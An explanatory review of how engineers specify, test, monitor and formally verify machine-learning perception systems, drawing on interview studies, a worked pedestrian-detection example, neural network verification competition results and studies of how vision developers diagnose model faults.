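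Engineers may work out what data they need from test results. One participant in Habibullah and colleagues' study said that if a model performs badly at night or in snow, the team can select more samples from those conditions. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it only works for weaknesses that the existing data can reveal. The same participant said that images containing animals are hard to find because someone has to search the recordings for them before annotation can begin.

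Bad weather also affects the labels. Another participant singled out rainy nights, when annotators may label people less accurately than by day. This is a particular problem for robustness tests because if the annotator and the network both overlook the same pedestrian, the test records a correct result. Difficult images could therefore make measured performance in rain too high.

Another participant could estimate from a function's requirements roughly how accurate perception had to be, but not how precise the annotations had to be. The necessary annotation precision depends on how the software works, so developers had to translate the requirements again, and the participant expected details to get lost. Image quality poses a similar problem. Engineers can measure sharpness objectively, but a given loss of sharpness doesn't cause a proportional loss of accuracy in the network.

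Workshop participants voted on which of these data topics mattered most, casting 46 votes across 19 topics. Data selection came first with six votes (13%) and data variation second with five (11%). Because the two were only one vote apart, the result is better evidence that both topics concerned participants than that one mattered more than the other.

### Choosing a metric and a threshold

Even with a clear domain and suitable data, a team still needs a metric and an acceptance criterion. The participants in the larger study could not disclose their targets because of confidentiality, so the interviews contain little about what companies consider good enough. One participant wondered whether it was enough to recognise 99% of bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark objects in an image. They also asked how to trade off precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the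 share of real objects that are detected).

The interviewees got little help from ISO 26262. One engineer in the ten-person study pointed out that the standard gives failure rates for hardware but only prescribes processes for software, a mismatch that also troubled the Swedish workshop participants in 2017. A participant in the larger study complained that the standard requires a product to always be correct and does not allow statistical targets. Another participant said that clients sometimes specify an annotation accuracy and then send data from which nobody could achieve it.

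Some teams assess the whole driving system statistically. One participant described running millions of scenarios and tracking broad measures of safety, performance and comfort. The participant also said that companies such as Waymo or Uber run 99.95% of their test cases virtually, but this is an outsider's figure, so it is weak evidence of what those companies do.

Other participants doubted that simulation could validate perception. One considered artificial camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light) not yet realistic enough, and thought that proving it was realistic might take more real data than the simulation would save. In the 2017 survey, simulated test cases received the most favourable ratings of any solution. The two findings are compatible because a simulator can be very useful for finding faults in a vehicle's decisions even if its results are not good evidence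 that the vehicle's camera will recognise a wet pedestrian.

### An illustrative requirement: pedestrians in rain at dusk

Suppose a product owner asks for "robust pedestrian detection in bad weather". Before the team can test whether a system meets this request, it has to define bad weather and decide how many errors are acceptable.

The team first chooses the operating conditions: city streets, speeds of up to 50 km/h, rain of up to 7.5 millimetres an hour, and natural light between 10 and 400 lux, roughly dusk. It must also decide how far away the system should detect a pedestrian. At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres a second. If the system takes half a second to react and the car then brakes at 5 metres per second squared on the wet road, it covers about 7 metres before braking and 19 metres while braking. The team therefore requires detection from at least 30 metres away.

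The team next considers variety. It distinguishes three levels of light, three levels of rain, four groups of pedestrians (adults, children, people with umbrellas, and wheelchair users), and two states of street lamps (on or off), which gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72 combinations. It counts encounters with different pedestrians instead of images, because a camera that takes ten images a second may photograph the same person 30 times in three seconds. Those 30 images provide much less information than 30 encounters.

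The team's acceptance criterion is that the system misses at most 1% of pedestrians, shown with 95% confidence. If the system misses nobody, 299 encounters are enough, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. But spread over 72 combinations, that is only about four encounters each. A system that missed half of all children in the heaviest rain would still have a 6% chance of detecting all four. Testing each combination separately takes 72 × 299 = 21,528 encounters.

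That test would be too strict in another way. A system that misses only 0.1% of pedestrians is ten times better than the team requires, but it would miss about 22 in 21,528 encounters and almost certainly fail the test for at least one combination. The team would have to collect larger samples and allow some misses, or accept weaker evidence for some combinations.

A perception system needs a limit on false alarms. If the limit is one per 100 hours, about 300 hours without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the system meets it. Testing this in rain at dusk would take a single car about 600 rainy evenings, because each might provide only half an hour of suitable light. This makes simulation appealing, despite doubts about its realism.

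The final claim might read as follows:

*On city streets at up to 50 km/h, in rain of up to 7.5 mm an hour and natural light of 10 to 400 lux, the system detects at least 99% of pedestrians at 30 metres or more in each of the 72 combinations, and raises at most one false alarm per 100 hours. The test shows each figure with 95% confidence.*

A tester can now show that the claim is false, which was impossible with the original request. Whether 99% is safe enough depends on the rest of the vehicle. One participant in the larger study described using different sensors and algorithms in parallel, so that they would be unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. If the camera misses 1% of pedestrians and a radar misses 2%, and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 0.02% of the time. If rain causes both to fail on the same people, that figure could be as high as 1%.

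### What engineers said about runtime monitors

The claim does not cover heavier rain. In those conditions the vehicle has to detect that it has left its design domain, which participants in the larger study regarded as a separate challenge. A runtime monitor could do this by checking the rain and light, or by checking the network's output for signs of errors.

Either kind of monitor needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. Five of the ten people in the smaller study had difficulty defining metrics for such rules. One candidate is the confidence score that a network produces with each answer, but one interviewee didn't know which score would ensure a correct classification. A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that the network is right 90% of the time. To find out, a team has to collect many answers with scores near 0.9 and count how many are correct. If the team does this in dry daylight,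 the result may not hold in rain, when the monitor matters most. Heyn and colleagues therefore recommend relating confidence scores to measured performance before relying on them.

It would also help to know how the network fails. In conventional software, engineers can trace how a fault in one component spreads through the system. Four interviewees could see only what went into a model and what came out. One blamed a supplier that would not disclose the details, and Heyn and colleagues recommend avoiding such restrictive protection of intellectual property. Disclosure would probably solve only part of the problem, because a team with access to every weight may still be unable to explain a particular mistake. The same interviewee also called the neural network itself a black box.

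Five interviewees found that their companies' safety standards gave no suitable guidance for developing machine-learning models. Companies therefore often base the safety argument on a conventional monitor, as in the safety cage. One function developer objected that this moves safety "from the model to the monitor", when it should come from both together. A functional safety manager said that if the monitor has a safety integrity level and the network has only ordinary quality management, engineers must ensure that the network can't disrupt the monitor, for instance by overwriting its memory. This property, called freedom from interference, requires protected memory and safe communication between the two.

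The monitor also takes up some of the limited capacity of a car's computers, so one interviewee wanted monitors to use little memory and processing power, or even to run on a separate device. Time is limited too, because a camera that takes ten images a second leaves 100 milliseconds to process each one. If the perception software needs 85 milliseconds, a monitor that runs after it on the same processor has 15 milliseconds before the system falls behind.

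The interviewee had also noticed that the true positive rate fell when detections had to pass a second check. In the invented example, a monitor that rejected 2% of correct detections would reduce the detection rate from 99% to about 97%, and the system would no longer meet its criterion. Teams therefore need to test the model and the monitor together, because a monitor that performs very well by itself may make the combined system miss more pedestrians.

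All the quotations about overhead come from this one person, who developed and tested automated-driving functions, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The problem isn't limited to cars, since *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a general review of monitoring, also lists computing, storage and delay among the overheads. Heyn and colleagues suggest dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, which might reduce the monitor's overhead, but they did not build such a system to test this. Their proposal would also place more demands on the model, which would increase the need for the data requirements that interviewees found so hard to write.

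### Later interviews and other industries

More recent interviews have focused on data and requirements for automotive perception. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) reports on 16 interviews, held between March and June 2025, with people from 13 organisations, including a car maker, suppliers and data companies. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) draws on 14 interviews at six companies about requirements for annotation, and *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) covers errors in the labels. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) covers cases where information from the test data enters training, which can make test results look better than they should.

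These papers don't all provide independent evidence. The two on annotation list participants with the same roles and years of experience at a data company and a car maker, which suggests that they share interviewees. More than one paper also draws on the 19 people in Habibullah and colleagues' study. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg led all three of the earlier studies, so similar findings may partly reflect similar contacts and questions.

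Most of this evidence comes from automotive work. Even the ten-person study, which includes telecommunications and camera companies, has nobody from medicine, rail or aviation. Some of the concepts are used in other industries. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, for instance, cites a 2024 conference paper on runtime monitoring for AI-based aviation systems that starts from the operational design domain. But the difficulties could differ a good deal between industries. A train keeps to a known track, so its engineers may find the domain's boundary easier to draw than a car's engineers do. The developers of a network that reads medical scans have to specify which patients and scanners it should handle, and a hospital may replace its scanner after testing.

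## What engineers say about formal proof

The hypothetical test for pedestrians in rain at dusk would take more than 21,000 encounters and could still miss a situation in which the network fails. A formal proof rules out such failures within the region of inputs it covers. Respondents to the 2017 survey found formal methods "moderately promising", though few of them knew much about machine learning. The value of a proof for a neural network depends on whether the tools can produce one and whether the inputs it covers resemble a real hazard.

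### How a verifier works

Many image classifiers use units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. This switching makes a network much harder to analyse than the linear classifier with 400 inputs, for which a single multiplication gave the answer.

A tiny invented network shows the problem. Its only input, x, can be anything from −1 to 1. It has two units, and it outputs "obstacle" when this score is above zero:

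score = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The verifier has to show that the score is above zero for every x in the range. The simplest method calculates the range of each unit separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the score can't be lower than 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. That bound is correct but too loose to settle whether the score ever drops below zero, because the method allows both units to reach 1 together, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

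One remedy, called branch and bound, is to split the region and check each part. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs zero and the score is at least 0.5. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs zero and the score is also at least 0.5. The two halves cover the region, so the property holds.

The other remedy is to calculate better bounds. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1 because x cancels, so the score is at least 0.5 and no split is necessary. The leading tools carry linear bounds like these through every layer of a network, adjust the lines to tighten the bounds, and split the region if the result is still inconclusive.

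Verifying a large network can require a huge number of splits. Any unit whose input might be positive or negative can be on or off, so 30 such units have more than a billion combinations. Good bounds rule out many combinations at once, but they may not rule out enough. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Verifiers therefore work with a time limit, and many first run a quick search for a counterexample, since a single failing input is enough to disprove the property.

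### What current tools can handle

The best public evidence about these tools comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that started in 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools and lists 16 sets of instances in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 instances. The table shows the 2026 results for five of the tools.

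| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled | Wrong results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | None listed |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | None listed |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the instances. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs an attack and then calculates linear bounds, but never splits the region. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The lack of splitting probably explains much of the gap in proofs, but not all of it, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor. The comparison suggests that a simple attack finds most of the failures a sophisticated verifier would find, and that the verifier's extra methods mainly help when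 the network is robust.

The 94% is weak evidence about the networks in cars, because the instances are not a sample of industrial problems. Almost a third (1,080) involve sentence classifiers with just 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units. The vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The object detector takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, and its designers replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one. The competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but it accounts for only 18 instances, and some of those allow a change to a single pixel. However, the designers of several sets removed the easiest instances, which makes the tools look worse than they would on a random selection.

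A new set of instances gives a better idea of how much computing time proof takes. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, took six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 images. Those attempts alone would take about 35 days if run one after another.

Timeouts can also make it impossible to say which network is better. Two of the classifiers differ only in width, and the verifier checked both for changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value. It proved the narrower one correct and robust on 66.0% of the images, and the wider one on 60.3%. But it left 6.6% of the images undecided for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider one. The true figures could therefore be as high as 72.6% and 74.6%, so the wider network may be more robust.

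Training for provability also lowers accuracy. When the limit was 8/255, the classifiers recognised about 57% of unaltered images and were provably robust on about 35%. The images were small pictures of ten kinds of object, which are far easier to classify than a street scene is to interpret.

### A survey of engineers at Bosch

Few of the people who enter such competitions have to get a product approved. For *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) asked 41 automotive engineers at the supplier Bosch about formal verification. Eleven were safety managers or safety engineers, and most of the others were systems engineers, research engineers or specialists in architecture and verification. Nineteen had applied formal methods to automated driving.

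The questionnaire mainly concerned model checking and did not mention neural networks. In model checking, a program explores every state that a model of a system can reach. For example, engineers may require an airbag to fire whenever a sensor detects a collision, and divide the work between a component that interprets the sensors and another that fires the airbag. A model checker can determine whether the requirements for the two components together guarantee the original requirement. If they don't, it produces a counterexample, a sequence of states that leads to the failure.

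Most respondents thought formal verification makes systems safer. Fourteen said "definitely", 15 "very probably" and six "probably", together 85% of the sample. They were less sure that formal methods are usable in real development. Thirty-four gave a positive answer, but only 21 chose one of the two strongest options, compared with 29 on safety.

The comments help explain the difference. One safety engineer thought verification useful if a company was willing to pay for it and had well-trained people. But the engineer had seen such ideas fail "too many times in industry" and concluded that in most cases it was "not yet ready for production", despite having answered that verification would very probably make systems safer. A verification engineer suspected that it took too much effort for the benefit. Those who considered formal methods only "possibly" usable all saw scalability as the main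 barrier.

Others had seen the benefits of formal proof. A verification expert reported that even small state machines for switching automated-driving functions on and off can contain potentially critical errors that conventional testing would never have found. A state machine is much simpler than a neural network, because an engineer can list its states and say which transitions are wrong.

Many engineers had difficulty understanding the results. Thirty of the 41 found it at least slightly hard to identify inconsistent specifications, and 18 found formal notation hard to understand, including five of the 11 who rated themselves experts. More than half thought that clearer notation would definitely increase the use of formal methods. One disagreed, arguing that writing the formal model is the hard part and that anyone who can do it can cope with the notation.

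These figures probably overstate the industry's enthusiasm. Kaleeswaran and colleagues recruited through company mailing lists and personal referrals, and sought people with at least basic knowledge of formal methods, so the sample excludes engineers who had never considered using them. Some of the researchers also worked for Bosch and were in effect surveying their colleagues. Most of the questions were about opinions. The question closest to practice was how respondents had looked for inconsistent specifications, and 18 mentioned model checking and ten manual review.

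In a second study, 13 of the engineers tried to understand a model checker's raw output, then used a tool the researchers had designed to explain it in terms closer to ordinary language. Most found the explanation better and quicker to understand. The study had no control group, and everyone saw the raw output first, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

### Interviews with verification specialists

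In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who use deductive verification, a more demanding method that proves a program does what its specification says. The user usually has to write the specification and guide the proof, either step by step or by adding annotations to the code. The researchers excluded one interview because the participant lacked relevant experience.

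The sample leans heavily towards research. Twenty-one interviewees worked in universities or the public sector and nine in industry, and 17 helped develop tools they used. However, 27 of the interviews covered projects at companies or with industrial partners. The most common subjects were algorithms, cryptography, security and systems software.

Many of the 29 people who build verification tools did not recommend them widely. Ten raised the balance of costs and benefits as a barrier, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive". Twenty-two said that verification is most useful for critical software. Thirteen recommended combining it with other methods, such as testing, or had done so themselves. Their reservations are more convincing than their praise because they have a stake in verification.

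The most frequently mentioned obstacle was expertise, which 19 engineers said verification requires a lot of. Sixteen mentioned slow tools. Twelve mentioned the work of maintaining proofs, since a small change to a program can break a proof that used to succeed. Eleven said that verification is feasible only with well-defined requirements, or that it is of limited use without them. In some projects, writing the specification took more effort than proving that the program met it.

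Twelve of the interviewees described a project as successful because verification had uncovered errors in the code or its specification. A failed proof can therefore be worth the effort if it leads an engineer to a real fault. Ten valued tools that produce a counterexample when a proof fails, because otherwise the solver often returns only "unknown".

### What carries over to neural networks

Both studies concern conventional systems, so any conclusion about neural networks is an inference. Some of the obstacles probably matter less for networks and others more.

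Expertise may be less of a problem. A network verifier needs no step-by-step guidance, and a local robustness property has the same form for every image, so software can generate thousands of properties from a test set. NeuralSAT's developers say it runs on the competition's many kinds of network without tuning. SuperSimple, which is partly meant to show what a non-expert could achieve, settled 46% of the instances. But many verifiers still need careful configuration, and Ladner and colleagues list reducing tuning as an aim for future competitions.

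Maintenance would also change, because retraining a network can alter every weight and so invalidate all earlier proofs about it. The team can run the verifier again instead of repairing those proofs by hand. This mostly takes computing time, but a team that retrains every few days would never catch up if its network takes weeks to verify.

Requirements are probably harder to write for networks than for ordinary software. A programmer can define exactly what it means for a list to be sorted, but nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like. Local robustness doesn't need one, because it requires only that the network give the same answer for all images close to one that a person has labelled. This property is easy to write, but it is much weaker than the claim that the network detects pedestrians.

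The advice to concentrate on critical components is also hard to follow. An architect at Bosch recommended checking only the relevant aspects of a system instead of modelling all of it. In conventional software the critical part may be a small module, but in an automated car the perception network is both critical and very large. Proof is more realistic for smaller learned components, such as a controller with a few inputs.

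Eight of the 29 interviewees hoped that AI would reduce the work of writing specifications and proofs. AI is also starting to help build the verifiers themselves. The developers of Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. This suggests that a good verifier may soon take much less work to develop, but that doesn't help an engineer decide what the verifier should prove.

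### Whether the region matches the hazard

For some networks, engineers can describe the hazard directly. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Their five inputs describe the relative position and motion of two aircraft. One property, written by the engineers who designed the system, forbids the network from reporting "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The property applies to a range of distances, angles and speeds, so a proof covers a hazard that a pilot would recognise. The proofs are feasible because each network has only 300 neurons, although some took days with the original method.

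The case for proof is strongest in aircraft collision avoidance. An aircraft can approach at infinitely many combinations of angle and speed, so testing can't cover them all. If the network gives dangerous advice only within a very narrow range, random tests may well miss it, whereas a completed proof covers every combination.

Image networks are different because their inputs are pixels, and real hazards don't correspond to simple ranges of pixel values. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark is meant to represent a moving camera. For each image, its designers calculate each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement, and the proof must cover every combination of values in between. Most of those combinations are images that no camera movement would produce, so the verifier may fail to find a proof, or may find a counterexample that could never occur. The movements are also tiny.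 The designers give the examples of a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, far less than the vibration of a robot or a car.

Cordeiro and colleagues, who develop verification tools and languages, acknowledge that a specification should cover the inputs the network will meet in operation, but that in most cases nobody can define that set mathematically. Researchers usually approximate it with small regions around the images they already have. A new photograph will normally fall outside all of these regions, since even a slight movement changes many pixels by more than the limit allows. The proofs therefore hold for the regions around the test images, but any conclusion about the next image on the road is statistical. If 66.0% of 10,000 test images are provably robust, that percentage estimates the share of new images that would be, with a margin of error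 of about one percentage point, and only if the new images come from the same source as the test images.

One reply from verification researchers is to define the region with a generative model, although the result then depends on that model's quality. One of the competition's benchmarks does this with slanted versions of a handwritten digit, so the region consists of plausible distortions instead of arbitrary pixel changes. But the benchmark covers only one kind of distortion, applied to simple digits.

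Cordeiro and colleagues also want to connect the proof about the network to a proof about the whole system. They divide the argument into three steps. For emergency braking, for example, engineers would first prove a property of the network's numerical inputs and outputs. They would then show that this property implies that the system detects real pedestrians within a certain range. Finally, they would show that a car with such a detector brakes in time. Existing verifiers handle only the first step. For cameras, the second step is the hardest because it needs the missing definition of what a pedestrian looks like.

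Better languages for writing specifications would remove some obstacles. In the format that most tools used until recently, a robustness property for a single small image could take a couple of thousand lines, and a property could refer to only one network. Version 2.0 of the format, released in 2026, allows several networks and non-linear conditions, and every set of instances in the competition's main track is now available in it. Engineers can therefore specify more of what a system should do, but someone still has to know what those requirements are.

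The network that the tool analyses also differs from the one that runs in the vehicle. Most verifiers model the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard, who found inputs on which a supposedly proven network fails because of rounding. The camera and the software that prepares its images introduce larger differences. In one study that Cordeiro and colleagues cite, accuracy varied by 6% between platforms when the researchers considered the whole process from camera to classification.

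Verifiers can also contain bugs. NeuralSAT had 94 faulty results in the competition, counting both wrong answers and missing counterexamples, so not all of them were false proofs. A false proof could lead a team to stop testing, so some verifiers produce a certificate that a separate, much simpler program can check, which means an assessor has to trust only the checker. Ladner and colleagues would like the competition to require certificates eventually.

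### When a proof is out of reach

Some tools provide only a statistical guarantee when a network is too large to verify. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, first tries random inputs to find a counterexample. If it finds none, it calculates rough bounds, then tighter ones, and finally attempts an exact analysis if possible. For larger networks, it has a method based on conformal prediction, which its developers say scales better but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

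In conformal prediction, a tester might draw 999 random inputs from the region and record how far the correct class leads the runner-up on each. Suppose the smallest lead is 0.2. If the next input comes from the same distribution, its lead is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it is below 0.2 is at most one in 1,000. The calculation only requires running the network, so it works for a network of any size.

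That figure is an average over all the samples the tester might have drawn, so it doesn't guarantee a failure rate below one in 1,000 for this particular network. The stricter calculation for about 1,000 trials without a failure gave an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence.

A summary can easily obscure the difference between a statistical result and a proof. Another entrant in the competition, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when its search of the region suggests that no violation exists. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", meaning that they are not proofs. The organisers still include 204 of them in their count of proven properties, because they treat an answer as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

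Statistical guarantees avoid the difficulty of scaling proofs to large networks, but they can still cover the wrong inputs. Random noise added to an image of a dry street resembles rain no better than a box of pixel values around that image does. If testers can sample real recordings of rain, the statistical result is more relevant to driving than a proof about small pixel changes. A proof is better evidence when the danger is an attacker or a fault that shifts every pixel in the same direction, provided the verifier finishes.

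## How computer-vision developers search for failures

A proof or a statistical test checks a property that someone has already chosen. The developer of a new image classifier often starts with less, perhaps a test score and a folder of misclassified images. For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners about how they would find such a model's faults and decide whether to release it.

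### A shared scenario with planted faults

The participants were data scientists, data engineers and software engineers from 17 organisations. All had worked for at least three years in industry or public bodies such as hospitals. Four had built computer-vision models only a few times, seven had built them for up to four years, and seven for longer. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, professional social networks and referrals, and did not pay them.

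In the scenario, a company wants to help blind people understand the rooms they are in. An intern has collected photographs through Google, trained a network to recognise five kinds of room, and left. Participants saw the model's test accuracy, some images with its labels, and a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the model labels each kind of room correctly or as another kind. They then had to explain aloud whether the model was ready and what they would do next.

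The researchers had planted several faults. For example, televisions appeared in every living room and in no other room, so the network could learn to recognise televisions instead of living rooms. There was also a distribution shift, because the training images were polished photographs from the web, whereas blind users would take everyday pictures at home with simple cameras.

The researchers knew which faults were present, so they could see who overlooked them. Asking developers about their habits would have revealed less, because developers can truthfully say that they check their data carefully, which shows little about what those checks miss. Everyone discussed the same model, so the answers were easier to compare, and nobody had to reveal an employer's secrets.

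But participants only described what they would do. They did not receive the training code, retrain the model or face a deadline. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which failures developers think of than of how they behave.

### From a wrong answer to an explanation

Most participants started with the confusion matrix and the most frequent errors. Two experienced participants preferred to start with the rarest errors, which they considered the hardest, hoping that solving them would also fix common ones. Another wanted to study both.

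They then looked for causes in different orders. The experienced participants worked by elimination, starting with the network's architecture and the number of images in each class, and examining the content of the images last. Less experienced participants usually went straight to the data, partly because they knew less about changing the network. The planted faults were in the images, so the experienced participants would have reached them late.

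Experts usually looked for faults in the architecture or training settings by training several versions and keeping the best, without a specific theory of what was wrong. Choosing the version with the best score can make it look better than it is. Suppose 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the developer tests each on 500 images. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best score would be about 92.5% on average, just by luck. Versions tested on the same images tend to share errors, which reduces the effect, but the developer still needs fresh images for the final test.

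Participants searched for faults in the data by comparing misclassified images with correctly classified ones to find a pattern. One participant suspected that the model had confused a bedroom with a living room because the bed had an unusual shape, and suggested adding more images of such beds to the training data.

Only three participants described testing an explanation like this before acting on it. One would cover part of the image and see whether the model's answer changed. Most of the other participants would change the data or the model, retrain, and check whether the results improved.

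Suppose a network recognises 98% of living rooms with a television but only 50% of those without one. If every living room in the test set has a television, the developer measures 98%. If 40% of users' living rooms have none, the rate in use is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 79%. The developer would not discover this problem by retraining the network and measuring 98% again on the same test set, but could discover it by making two copies of 100 test images and covering the television in one copy and an equally large patch of wall in the other. If the number of correct answers falls sharply only when the television is covered, the network depends on the television.

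Untested explanations of failures are often wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 computer-science students to look at groups of images and describe where an object detector did badly. The researchers then tested 136 of the descriptions on other images that fit them. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object.

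Only 51% of the descriptions were correct. The figure was 35% when students had looked at randomly chosen errors, which resembles manual inspection. With two automated tools that group similar errors, it was 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino, though only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Even when a student's description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown by a tool, it was correct only 60% of the time. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the tools select for errors. If a tool shows 15 failures on snowy streets, the user doesn't see the snowy streets that the detector handled well. Practitioners who know their own data might do better than these students, but they would still need to check their descriptions.

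### Failures that the test score conceals

Seventeen of the 18 participants in the Delft interviews discussed which features the model had learned, but only two raised its robustness to natural changes in the images. One of them noted that the training photographs were always bright, while a phone picture taken on a cloudy day could be very dark. Several participants said they weren't concerned about distribution shift because they would try to collect representative training data anyway. That is a sensible way to avoid distribution shift in a new project, but the intern's model already had this problem.

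Balayn and colleagues report that 75% of participants with medium or high experience did not discuss looking for hidden failures until prompted. That can't be exact for 14 people, but it suggests 10 or 11 of them. The researchers had stressed where the training images came from, so this fault was not especially obscure.

The paper's comparisons between experience levels are less certain than its overall result, because it lists seven participants at one level of experience in some quotations and at a different level in others, without explaining the change.

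*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a network that appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on marks specific to each hospital. The marks correlated with how common pneumonia was at the hospital, so the network could do well on X-rays from the same hospitals without learning to recognise the disease. A test set from the same source as the training data can't reveal such failures.

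### Research tools and explanation methods

Participants used few tools from research. They mentioned TensorBoard, which plots a network's progress during training. One participant used t-SNE, which places similar images close together on a map. The only common explanation method was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer.

Some participants used saliency maps to look for misleading features. Others used the general shape of the highlighted areas to judge whether a network had memorised its training images. Participants also used the maps for a final check before release or showed them to clients. One would not look at them if accuracy reached 99.9%. Another saw little reason to interpret a model when people can't interpret their own brains.

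Balayn and colleagues mainly attribute the limited use of research tools to developers not knowing about them. Awareness might not be enough, because when the researchers showed experienced participants an unfamiliar method that summarises a model's behaviour as written rules, only half could think of a use for it. Practitioners may be more receptive when they can try a tool. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) introduces Barlow, a tool that looks for visual features associated with errors, and reports that 14 Microsoft practitioners were enthusiastic about it after an hour-long session. Their enthusiasm doesn't establish that they diagnosed the failures correctly.

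An earlier experiment by the Delft group provides better evidence because participants worked with a real model. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 practitioners a bird classifier with planted faults and an interface with several kinds of explanation. For instance, every training picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus. About two-thirds of the participants identified faults. Each identified fault earned half a point, or one point if the participant also proposed a suitable remedy, and the average score was 3.5.

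Participants tended to miss misleading features when the model's answer was correct, unless the researchers prompted them. Some assumed that anything a saliency map highlighted in a correctly classified image must be a good feature. One participant noticed a colour bias in a few images, found more examples that seemed to confirm it, and stopped looking for other faults.

The experiment had no comparison group without the interface, so it can't show how much the explanations helped. The researchers also directed participants to four particular failures after they had explored freely, so the average is a poor guide to what developers would find alone. The two Delft papers may not be independent, because the bird study began with 18 preparatory interviews about a room classifier, which may be the same ones that *Faulty or Ready?* reports.

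A more basic limitation of saliency maps is that they cannot reveal a cause that is only in the training data. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a coloured patch to some training images, and the network learned to rely on it. It later mistook a sheep without a patch for a cow, and a saliency map of that sheep could not reveal the patch as the cause.

Some participants in the room study wanted a summary of the objects that appeared across many misclassified images, so they wouldn't have to inspect each one. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) have since proposed a similar summary, a table of how strongly named parts of images, such as a dog's eyes, influence a model's answers.

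Other studies suggest that much of this work is still improvised. In the expert study for *iNNspector* (2024), another debugging tool, only one developer reported debugging models systematically, and only "occasionally". Interviewees in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) used commercial logging tools, but some relied more on printed messages and small tests. One had written scripts to record each failure in a table, and another asked ChatGPT to write the code for investigating failures.

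### Repairing the model and deciding that it is ready

Participants proposed very different repairs for the room classifier. Experts often suggested changing the architecture or penalising certain errors more heavily during training. Others wanted to add images or hide misleading objects, such as a cat that appeared only in dining rooms. Some with little computer-vision experience suggested using separate models for rooms the network often confused, or writing rules by hand to correct its answers.

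Methods for removing a network's dependence on a misleading feature often require information that developers lack. Delzer and Bender compared five such methods on image tasks with little data. Methods that used explanations generally worked best, but four of the five needed labels showing which images contained the misleading feature. A developer who hasn't noticed the feature can't supply those labels, and an automated tool for grouping images this way worked poorly when one group was very small.

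Small groups also make it hard to choose between repaired models. If the validation set (the images used to compare versions) has only two living rooms without a television, a single image changes that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points.

Participants had no agreed rule for when to stop repairing the model. The table lists some of the approaches they described and a weakness of each.

| Basis for the decision | What a participant said | Weakness |
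|---|---|---|
| A fixed figure | Accuracy should exceed 95%, because the users are blind and safety comes first | An average can hide a dangerous kind of error |
| Existing models | Without knowing how hard the task is, one can't say what accuracy is acceptable | The existing models may not be good enough either |
| Human agreement | The model need not be more accurate than people | A blind user may be unable to notice the error |
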